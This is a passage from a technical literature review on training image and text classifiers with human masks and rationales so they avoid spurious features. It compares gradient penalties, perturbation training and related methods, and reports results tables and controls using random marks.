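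Theorem 2 applies to training on altered inputs, in which the model has to classify examples correctly after changes to the marked region. Some points in the input space will have a low loss after this training. The coverage *C* is the largest distance, along the spurious input, from any point to the nearest of these. The theorem gives an upper bound:

|*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂ + δ) − *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂)| ≤ 2*C* · (α/β) · δₘₐₓ · *f*ₘₐₓ

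δₘₐₓ is the largest possible change in the spurious input and *f*ₘₐₓ the largest value of the function. Suppose *s* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the loss is low only at the two ends, *C* is 0.5, because the midpoint is that far from either end. If it is also low at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, *C* is 0.05 and the bound is ten times smaller. Developers can therefore limit the reliance by covering more of the marked region's possible values, without making the whole model smoother.

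Both proofs are for Gaussian processes, so for deep networks they only suggest what to expect.

### Training on altered inputs

The training loss that Heo and colleagues propose uses the same masks as the gradient penalty, but it changes the marked region and checks the prediction:

loss = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α · max ℓ(*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ε), *y*)

ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, and α is now the weight of the second term. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the mask *m* by the perturbation ε value by value, so only marked inputs change. The maximum is over all perturbations that change no input by more than κ. Finding this maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the paper tries three approximations.

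Random perturbation draws several sets of noise from a normal distribution, adds each to the marked region and averages the losses. The counterexamples that Friedrich and colleagues tested are similar.

**Worst-case perturbation** uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for a change that makes the model fail. Each round uses the gradient to move every marked input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that leaves the permitted range to the edge. After seven rounds, the network trains on the altered image with its original label. PGD may miss the worst perturbation because it also follows gradients. In the patch example, a search starting exactly at *s* = 0 would stay there because the gradient is zero, but one starting from a slightly different value would not get stuck.

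**Certified perturbation** uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each marked value with the whole range it could take and calculates the resulting range at every unit. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − 3*s*, where the core input *a* is 1 and *s* can be anything from 0 to 1. The unit's value lies between −1 and 2, or between 0 and 2 after a ReLU. Repeating this through the last layer gives a range for every class score. Training then computes the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct class's lowest score is still higher than the others' highest scores, no change to the marked values within their ranges can alter the prediction.

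The ranges are usually too wide because IBP ignores that different units depend on the same input. For example, *s* − *s* is always 0, but if *s* ranges from 0 to 1, IBP gives a range of −1 to 1. This error accumulates from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for networks of fewer than four layers.

The effect of all three methods depends on the size of the perturbations. In the patch example, moving *s* from 0 to 0.1 changes the score by only 2.8% of *c*, so training with a range of 0.1 would barely affect the reliance. The methods also take longer than ordinary training, with the gradient penalty taking 2.3 times as long on skin lesion images, IBP 2.2 times and PGD 4.9 times.

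### Many inputs with the same spurious evidence

Perturbation has a weakness of its own when the marked region is large. Proposition 1 in the same paper considers a linear model that predicts a number *y* from *D* irrelevant inputs and one relevant input. Each irrelevant input is an exact copy of *y*, while the relevant input is *y* plus noise with variance 1/*K*. Training adds independent random noise with variance 1 to every irrelevant input. The fitted weights are:

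- 1/(*K* + *D*) on each irrelevant input
- *K*/(*K* + *D*) on the relevant input

With *K* = 10 and a single irrelevant copy, the relevant weight is 10/11, or about 0.91. With 90 copies, it is 0.1, and the copies have a combined weight of 0.9. Each copy has different noise, so the noise mostly cancels out when the model averages them. The average of 90 copies has a noise variance of 1/90, which makes it a better guide to *y* than the relevant input, whose noise variance is 1/10.

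A perfect worst-case search would avoid this problem by shifting all the copies in the same direction, which would move the prediction by 0.9 times the shift. But PGD may not find that combination of shifts in a deep network with thousands of marked pixels.

The gradient penalty needs no search, but it also gets weaker as the number of copies grows. A weight of 0.9 on one input gives a squared gradient of 0.81, while the same weight spread evenly over 90 inputs gives squared gradients that sum to 0.009. Developers can compensate by increasing λ₁. Heo and colleagues also tried adding the gradient penalty to the PGD and IBP losses.

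### Results on four datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the first three datasets, averaged over three runs. For Salient-ImageNet, it gives relative core sensitivity (RCS), where 100 is the best score.

| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions | Salient-ImageNet (RCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 | – |
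| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | – |
| Random perturbation | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| PGD + gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| IBP + gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

This version of Decoy-MNIST is harder than the one Ross and colleagues made in 2017, whose grey squares cover only about 2% of each image. Here the decoy is a colour that fills half of the image, and the digit and the decoy swap sides at random. The test decoys always indicate a wrong digit instead of a random one. The groups are the ten digits, so worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the hardest digit.

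The combined methods did far better than either of their parts alone. The gradients in the marked half may explain why. Their median size was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP, but they were 0.26 times as large as the gradients in the digit's half with the penalty and 0.05 times as large with IBP. The penalty had made the network insensitive to almost everything, including the digit, which is consistent with over-smoothing. IBP kept the network sensitive to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy.

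These scores depend on the settings. Reducing the weight of the gradient penalty from 1 to 0.0001 lowered the PGD combination's score from 95.8% to 57.2%, and reducing the perturbation range from 3 to 0.1 lowered it to 30.0%. Heo and colleagues chose the settings using validation images in which the decoy indicated a wrong digit. A developer who has only masks would lack such disambiguating data.

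**Plants.** The task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, but the nutrient solution behind the leaf also predicts the label. For the main test, the researchers replaced the background with a uniform average colour. They also tried adding noise to the background, and this comes closest to testing the difference between local insensitivity and global independence:

| Noise level | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | PGD + gradient penalty |
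|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 60.6 |
| 30 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 50.8 |

With little noise, the gradient penalty alone and the combination gave almost the same worst-group accuracy. With more noise, the gradient penalty alone lost much of its benefit, as one would expect if the penalty had mainly reduced sensitivity to small changes. The combination also lost accuracy, so it had not made the model independent of the background either.

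The ISIC skin lesion images fall into three groups: benign lesions with a coloured patch, benign lesions without one, and cancers, which never have patches. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The model became less likely to call a lesion cancerous, whether or not it was.

Worst-group accuracy rose, but this may not mean that the model got better at recognising cancer. Averaging the accuracies of the two groups without patches gives 67.8% for ordinary training, 65.2% for the gradient penalty and 70.0% for PGD with the gradient penalty. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Under the gradient penalty, accuracy on the cancer group had a standard deviation of 11.3 points across runs.

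A more direct test replaced the patches in benign images with their average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the PGD model, from 98.5% to 81.6% for the IBP model and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP with the gradient penalty. The editing itself may have caused some of the fall, and results varied widely between runs. Still, models trained on perturbed patches also seem to have kept using them, perhaps because removing a patch changes the image more than the training perturbations did, or in a different way.

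**Salient-ImageNet.** This collection of photographs comes with masks of core and spurious regions that people have checked. The experiment used about 600 images from six classes and a ResNet-18, a common image network, already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. RCS compares accuracy *A* when noise covers everything outside the core region with accuracy *B* when noise covers everything outside the spurious region:

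RCS = 100 · (*A* − *B*) / (2 · min(*M*, 1 − *M*)), where *M* = (*A* + *B*)/2

With *A* = 90% and *B* = 70%, for example, *M* is 80% and RCS is 50. The gradient penalty raised RCS by 4.6 points but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. PGD with the gradient penalty raised RCS by 17.1 points and kept accuracy at 94.6%. When the researchers added noise to the spurious region only, this model lost 0.8 points of accuracy, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training. But the PGD model had trained on similar changes, so the test may make it look better than it is.

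### Why CDEP did so much worse than in its own paper

Rieger and colleagues reported 97.2% accuracy for CDEP on the original Decoy-MNIST, where every penalty they tried did about equally well. The new version has far more spurious evidence to suppress, and CDEP's worst-group accuracy on it was 10.0%.

The two skin-lesion experiments used the same images but different networks. Rieger and colleagues trained only the last layers of VGG16, a large network already trained on ImageNet. Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, to treat all methods alike, and measured worst-group accuracy instead of the F1 score. In their experiment, CDEP still improved on ordinary training, from 55.9% to 60.9%, but was no longer clearly better than the gradient penalty. CDEP's benefit may depend on starting with a network that already has useful features.

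### Later methods and larger models

Instead of perturbing the input and checking the prediction, developers can perturb it and check the gradient. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, call this approach R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its penalty is the largest gradient anywhere within a set distance in the marked region:

λ · max ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

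If the range includes *s* = 0.5, the patch model no longer avoids the penalty, because its gradient there is 1.5*c*. More generally, if the gradient in the marked region has length at most δ all the way from one input to another, the output changes by at most δ times the distance. As before, the maximum is hard to compute, so R4 has random, worst-case and certified versions.

On the original Decoy-MNIST with small squares, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with the gradient penalty, 88.1% with the penalty combined with IBP, and 94.7% with certified R4. Ghitu and colleagues also tested two larger networks, including a ResNet-18 on Salient-ImageNet. There, worst-case R4 reached an RCS of 68.5, against 51.6 for the gradient penalty, and matched the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training.

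The other network was BERT, a language model, which the researchers trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then assigned the words at random in the test set. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with the gradient penalty (standard deviation 19.7 points) and 83.0% with worst-case R4 (standard deviation 12.3 points). Because adding a small number to a word makes no sense, R4 swaps words from a list of spurious ones and penalizes the largest gradient it finds, so the list determines which changes training covers. Neither experiment included the certified version, whose accuracy on smaller networks dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

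Their experiments also support the argument about smoothness. On Decoy-MNIST with weight decay held fixed, the earlier methods scored about equally well however many training images had masks, but their accuracy fell when weight decay moved away from its best value. Weight decay may therefore explain much of the success that earlier papers attributed to masks. Certified R4 needed no weight decay, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks at all.

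Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that the gradient penalty rarely improved on ordinary training when there was little data. Their own method masks out everything except the relevant region and trains the network's internal features for the full image to resemble those for the masked one. They trained networks on 50 triangles that pointed up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Average accuracy was 71.3% with labels alone, 59.6% with the gradient penalty and 83.3% with their method.

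Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to models that control robots. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes masking the less important parts of the camera image. *PerturBot* (2026) adds training scenes with a decoy object placed away from the path of the robot's hand. The decoy doesn't change the correct movement, so the new scenes need no new labels. The paper presents this as a way to make the shortcut insufficient in the data, but it doesn't guarantee what evidence the model will learn to use.

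In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared using masks to penalise attributions with using them to change the input. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, an image transformer with about 86 million parameters, to recognise clothing pasted onto photographs. The label correlated with a coloured square, the type of background or a colour tint over the whole image. Penalising attributions raised accuracy on test images without the correlation by at most 1.6 points on average. Adding training copies with the background replaced by a uniform colour raised it by up to 4.8 points. They chose the weight of each term by accuracy on those same test images, so both figures may be optimistic.

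Replacing the background helped most with the coloured square and with strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains after the background is replaced.

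## When explanation training helps, is it because the model relies on the right evidence?

A classifier trained with human marks showing the relevant evidence may do better on new data than one trained without them. This could be because it relies more on the marked evidence, or because the explanation penalty has other effects that have little to do with the marks, such as making the model smoother. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by examining trained models with attribution methods that were not used in the loss, and by repeating the training with meaningless marks.

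### Guided and unguided attributions

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that can process long texts, to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The excerpts come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which people labelled the sentiment of phrases as well as whole sentences. A simple rule turned the phrase labels into a rationale for each sentence.

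The explanation penalty was the average absolute difference between the model's attribution and the rationale. Attention weights add up to 1, so for attention the marked words shared the target equally. In a sentence with four marked words, each had a target of 0.25 and every other word had a target of 0.

Explanation training optimises a guided attribution, one that is part of the loss, to match the rationale. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about what the model uses. If the model relies more on the words marked in the rationale, unguided attributions, which researchers compute only after training, should also move towards the rationale.

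In some runs, the guided attribution was top-layer attention, the weights the last layer uses to combine information from all the words before the model classifies the text. In others, it was attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, or the input gradient multiplied by the input. ALTI and DecompX, two methods that trace each word's contribution through the whole network, were never guided. Ferreira and colleagues trained each version 15 times with different random seeds.

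They measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen rationale word scores higher than a randomly chosen non-rationale word. A meaningless attribution would have an AUC of about 50%.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
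| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Top-layer attention, constrained | **87.6** | 28.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | **89.1** | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

Bold marks the guided attribution. The penalty on top-layer attention raised that attribution's agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement for DecompX with the final classifier barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. ALTI's agreement rose by 5.5 points, so the penalty may have had a small effect beyond the guided attribution. Attention's agreement with the rationales improved only at the top layer.

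This can happen because the top layer doesn't receive separate words. It receives one vector for each word's position, and the layers below have already mixed information from other words into that vector. Suppose that a review contains "dull", which people marked, and "sequel", which they did not. The top layer gives the "dull" position a weight of 0.9 and the "sequel" position 0.1, which looks like good agreement. One layer down, however, the "dull" position took 0.2 of its content from "dull" and 0.8 from "sequel", while the "sequel" position kept its own content. Multiplying along each path gives:

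- "dull": 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- "sequel": 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82

The model can rely mostly on "sequel" even when its top-layer attention is almost entirely on "dull". Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers, so it would reveal the reliance on "sequel".

Including rollout in the training loss had almost no effect at first, even on rollout. Ferreira and colleagues chose the training settings by classification performance, which left the explanation loss at 0.064. Training on the explanation loss alone could lower it to 0.032. Giving the explanation loss more weight in the combined training brought it down to about 0.032 but made classification worse.

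They therefore tried a constrained version, in which training minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a bound *b*:

minimise *L*(classification) subject to *L*(explanation) ≤ *b*

They set *b* close to the lowest explanation loss they had reached without the classification task. With top-layer attention as the guided attribution, DecompX still didn't move. With rollout, DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3 and ALTI from 59.0 to 87.9, so the model now did seem to rely more on the marked words. But its classification scores fell, both on SST and on reviews from other sources. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for positive and negative reviews:

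| Test data | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Rollout, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Long film reviews (Movies) | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Amazon | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

The version that generalised best barely changed what the unguided attributions highlighted, and the version that changed them most generalised worse than ordinary training. Much of the average gain came from fewer bad runs. On the long film reviews, for instance, the penalty on attention reduced the standard deviation from 4.4 points to 2.4. Agreement with the rationales also did not predict which runs would do well on new sources, whether Ferreira and colleagues measured it on SST or on the new data.

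A rationale can leave out relevant words, and the constraint discourages the model from using those words too. It also pushes the model to treat all marked words as equally important. SST has no known spurious feature, so an unmarked word isn't necessarily one the model should ignore. For these reasons, the experiment doesn't show that relying on the right evidence hurts. It used one model and one task, but it does show that a guided attribution can change a great deal even when the evidence behind the predictions changes little.

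Dembinsky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about images in 2026. Guided training shifted the model's explanations towards the foreground more than it shifted the model's behaviour, and the explanations became less accurate about what the model was still sensitive to. They relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. They accept that penalising attributions can be useful when the marks reflect what causes the label.

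It may be possible to measure how easily training can get around an attribution. In a review of this literature on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Quintin proposes marking *every* feature that could be used for a task and penalising attributions to all of them. If the model is still accurate, it must be using evidence that the attribution misses, so the more accuracy survives, the weaker the attribution. Top-layer attention would probably do badly on this test.

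### Do the marks have to be meaningful?

HINT, the ranking penalty described earlier, raised accuracy on visual questions by about seven points when Selvaraju and colleagues used it with human attention maps. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with maps that made no sense. They also tested SCR, a related method that penalises a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does.

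For "irrelevant" cues, they inverted the human scores, so that a region people had rated 0.9 became 0.1. For random cues, they drew each region's score from a uniform distribution, either once or again in every epoch. They used the same test data as Selvaraju and colleagues, VQA-CPv2, where the common answers differ from those in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

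| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The content of the maps made no measurable difference to test accuracy. The models trained with human, irrelevant and random cues also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with about 90% overlap.

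All the versions lost accuracy on the training data, and Shrestha and colleagues think this loss explains the gain on the test data. Anything that weakens the habit of answering from the question alone helps on VQA-CPv2, even if the model makes no better use of the picture. On VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same between training and test, HINT with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

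To test this explanation, they replaced the cues with a term that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero, whether or not it is correct. For a correct answer with probability *p*, the two terms together are

−log *p* − log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest at *p* = 0.5, so the term mainly discourages confidence. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as HINT and SCR, although the term uses no information about where to look.

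The human maps had some effect on which regions the models relied on. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three most relevant regions. HINT and SCR did better on this measure with human cues than with meaningless ones, but only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded.

Quintin's best guess is that random marks help because they limit the size of the model's gradients and so make the model smoother. That would connect this result to the earlier argument about weight decay.

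### Better maps without better generalization, and the reverse

If models improve because they rely on the right evidence, those with the best attribution maps should also generalise best. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues looked for this relationship in chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019).

One of their tasks was to recognise pneumonia. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the two views look different. In the training set, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had one view, and in the test set 90% had the other. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease, and several methods used these boxes to discourage reliance on the rest of the image:

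- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the boxes.
- **ActDiff** gives the network both the full image and the shuffled version, and penalises the difference between its internal activations on the two.
- **Adversarial training** uses a second network that tries to tell these activations apart, and trains the first network to make this impossible.
- **GradMask** penalises gradients outside the boxes, as the penalty of Ross and colleagues does, but uses the difference between the two class scores.

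In the table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Overlap is the area shared by the boxes and the most highly attributed pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. All figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Method | AUC | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
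| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. ActDiff improved the AUC most, but its maps overlapped with the boxes slightly less than the maps from ordinary training did. GradMask's input gradients overlapped with the boxes most, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

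The two measures agreed more often on a second task, recognising enlarged hearts when the hospital predicted the diagnosis. ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. But masked training had the highest AUC, at 0.77 against 0.70 for ordinary training, although its overlap on input gradients was slightly lower. Better maps reliably went with better generalization only on synthetic images, where the spurious feature was a small box in a corner.

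One possible reason is that view affects the whole X-ray, including the lungs, so a box around the lungs can't separate the spurious feature from the core one. Viviano and colleagues also suggest that a network may learn a pattern inside the boxes and then respond to similar patterns outside them. They caution that their medical datasets were small and differed greatly between training and test.

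The maps may also have misrepresented what the models were using, in which case low overlap would be little evidence about reliance. Telling whether a model relied on the wrong evidence or the map was wrong requires measuring the map's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model uses.

### When human marks beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal, in *VISFIS* (2022), responded directly to Shrestha and colleagues. They argued that aligning the attribution is only one way to use a human mark, and combined it with three others. Their training loss rewards a model for:

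- giving the right answer when it receives only the marked regions (**sufficiency**)
- giving all answers equal probability when it receives only the unmarked regions (**uncertainty**)
- having small attributions on unmarked regions (**invariance**)
- having attributions whose pattern resembles the human one (**alignment**)

Sufficiency and uncertainty depend on how the model answers when evidence is missing, so a model can't satisfy them just by producing a more convincing map. Ying and colleagues removed a region by replacing the numbers that describe it with −1.

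They tested the method on three collections of visual questions. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has real photographs with marks derived from descriptions of each scene, and VQA-HAT uses the same kind of human maps as HINT. As in VQA-CPv2, the common answers changed between training and test. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
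|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

The marks clearly mattered here, since random ones made the model worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, perhaps by training it to ignore useful regions and answer from useless ones. VisFIS also improved accuracy when the common answers stayed the same, for example from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI, so it did more than weaken the model's reliance on common answers. With LXMERT, a stronger model, accuracy when the common answers changed rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%.

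When each was used alone on CLEVR-XAI, alignment added 4.8 points, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5. All four together added 7.0. Some of the gain did not need human judgment, since training the model to answer from *random* subsets of regions added 2.3 points, more than half of what sufficiency added with human marks.

VisFIS produced a more accurate model than ordinary training or alignment alone, but its maps were the least human-like. The rank correlation between model and human attributions was 0.23 with VisFIS, 0.29 with ordinary training and 0.37 with alignment alone.

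Ying and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a map's plausibility, which is its agreement with human marks, from its faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions that a map rates highest and recording how much the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful maps, predicted accuracy was about 90% for those that agreed best with people and about 12.5% for those that agreed least. Among the least faithful, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy. This correlation across individual predictions doesn't prove that better reliance caused the right answers. It may, however, explain why studies that look only at plausibility find inconsistent results.

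Their behavioural scores for sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance did not help predict which models would do well when the common answers changed. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the changed data, and adding the three scores gave 0.85.

### Rationales and random words

For text, much of the positive evidence comes from *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022). They trained BigBird with many combinations of guided attribution and explanation loss, then tested it on data from other sources. The penalties had little effect on performance on data like the training set, but a penalty on attention raised accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 96.2%. A penalty on gradients raised the F1 score from 46.2 to 55.3 on a new dataset for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

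Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that change its meaning. A model gets credit only if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews, the penalty on attention raised this score from 73.9% to 81.3%. This gain is harder to attribute to better knowledge of film vocabulary. On the sentence task, the same penalty raised the score only from 16.8% to 18.0%.

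On reviews from other sources, marking every word that appeared in a general list of positive and negative words worked about as well as using rationales specific to each example. It worked less well on artificial sentences that tested particular skills, such as handling negation. Joshi and colleagues also found that an hour spent on rationales improved performance on new data more than an hour spent on extra labels.

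These gains are useful, but their size is uncertain. Each result is an average of only three runs, and on the long film reviews ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With 15 runs of the same model, training data and penalty, Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of 2.1 points on those reviews instead of 6.3. The comparisons were also with ordinary training, so they don't show whether the rationales were necessary.

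In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control by comparing human rationales with an equal number of randomly chosen words in each text, avoiding the human-marked words where possible. They also tested a penalty that spreads attention evenly over all the words. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, on film reviews, hate speech and political opinions. The guided attribution was again top-layer attention. They used five explanation losses for the human and random marks, training sets of 100 examples upwards, and three seeds.

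Marking random words often helped as much as using human rationales. With BERT and 200 SST examples, one loss gave an F1 score of 0.86 with human marks and 0.89 with random ones. Ordinary training and training with evenly spread marks both gave 0.37, hardly better than giving every text the same label, so most of the gain probably came from avoiding failed training runs. With 500 longer film reviews, human marks gave 0.92 and random marks 0.80 under squared error, but human marks gave 0.81 and random marks 0.92 under absolute error.

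Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the penalty acts as noise that makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so the model could fit the data only by memorising it. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, but BERT trained with the penalty did not. The loss curves were similar whether the penalty used human or random marks.

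They also computed SHAP attributions, which estimate each word's influence by hiding different combinations of words. These unguided attributions did not move towards the rationales when attention did. This matches what Ferreira and colleagues found with other unguided attributions.

The result changed when there was a strong spurious feature to avoid. In part of a training set of 500 film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues replaced punctuation with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the same cue, on unmodified reviews, and on reviews with the cue reversed. The table gives F1 scores when 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, using squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa:

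| Model and marks | Same cue | Unmodified | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, even attention | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human rationales | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, none | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, even attention | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

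On unmodified reviews, BERT gained 28 points from human rationales and only 2 from random words. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so they also steered attention away from the cue. The human rationales must therefore have contributed something more. They probably helped BERT learn words that express praise and criticism, which it could use when the cue was missing.

Training with human rationales did not stop BERT from using punctuation. When the punctuation cue was reversed, BERT got almost every review wrong, with or without the penalty. DeBERTa's accuracy improved more, from 0.05 to 0.37, but it still followed the punctuation more often than the text. Testing only on unmodified reviews would have shown a large improvement and missed most of the remaining reliance.

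In this experiment, the models' behaviour changed with human rationales, yet Herrewijnen and colleagues report that SHAP did not reflect the change. An unguided attribution can therefore stay the same when a model has really improved, even though it can also expose a misleading guided attribution.

### How good do the marks have to be?

Masks meant to mark the right evidence can be wrong. Automatic segmentation, which divides a picture into objects, takes less work than drawing masks by hand, but it may outline the landscape instead of the dog in front of it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues compared such masks with those from their method, ALIGN, in which a second network, the masker, learns the masks during training.

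They first tested five already trained classifiers on pictures with everything outside the mask blurred. All five were more accurate with the masker's masks than with those from SAM, a widely used segmentation model. This suggests that SAM's masks often left out something the classifiers needed.

They then trained a ResNet-18 so that its Grad-CAM maps would match different kinds of mask. VLCS combines four collections of everyday photographs, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. For a control with little relation to the task, Hong and colleagues used the brightness of each pixel as the mask. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

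| Dataset | No guidance | SAM masks | Brightness masks | Learned masks (ALIGN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| LabelMe | 80.3 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Location 38 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| Location 43 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| Location 46 | 74.0 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
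| Location 100 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |

Both kinds of fixed mask lowered average accuracy, although Hong and colleagues write that both improved on training without guidance. The average was 82.8% without guidance, 82.4% with brightness masks and 82.1% with SAM masks, which lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets. A penalty based on plausible object outlines was therefore no better than one based on pixel brightness. The learned masks averaged 84.2%.

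Masks can do harm by leaving out core evidence as well as by including spurious evidence. Hong and colleagues prove that, on data like the training set, the best predictor limited to part of the relevant region can't have a lower expected error than the best one that uses all of it. Likewise, the constrained text classifiers might have scored lower because their rationales were incomplete.

ALIGN's masks, however, involve no human judgment. Its masker learns to select the region that maximises the gap between the classifier's confidence in the correct label when given only that region and its confidence when given only the rest of the image. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a mask that selects the grass would score well. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight of twelve tests on photographs from a different collection, so its masks may often favour the object. But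 the method receives no information about which evidence its designers want, so if a spurious cue correlates perfectly with the label, training could reinforce the classifier's reliance on that cue.

Human-marked regions contain information about which evidence a model should rely on. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) reports that penalising a model's most influential evidence when it lay outside these regions improved both accuracy and the location of the model's attributions. Applying the penalty more often helped at first, but applying it too often interfered with learning the task.

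In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied sufficiency, here a measure of how informative a rationale is for the label. They found that highly informative rationales were not likely to help a model classify the text correctly. Annotators who mark the most convincing words may therefore not be marking the ones that correct the model.

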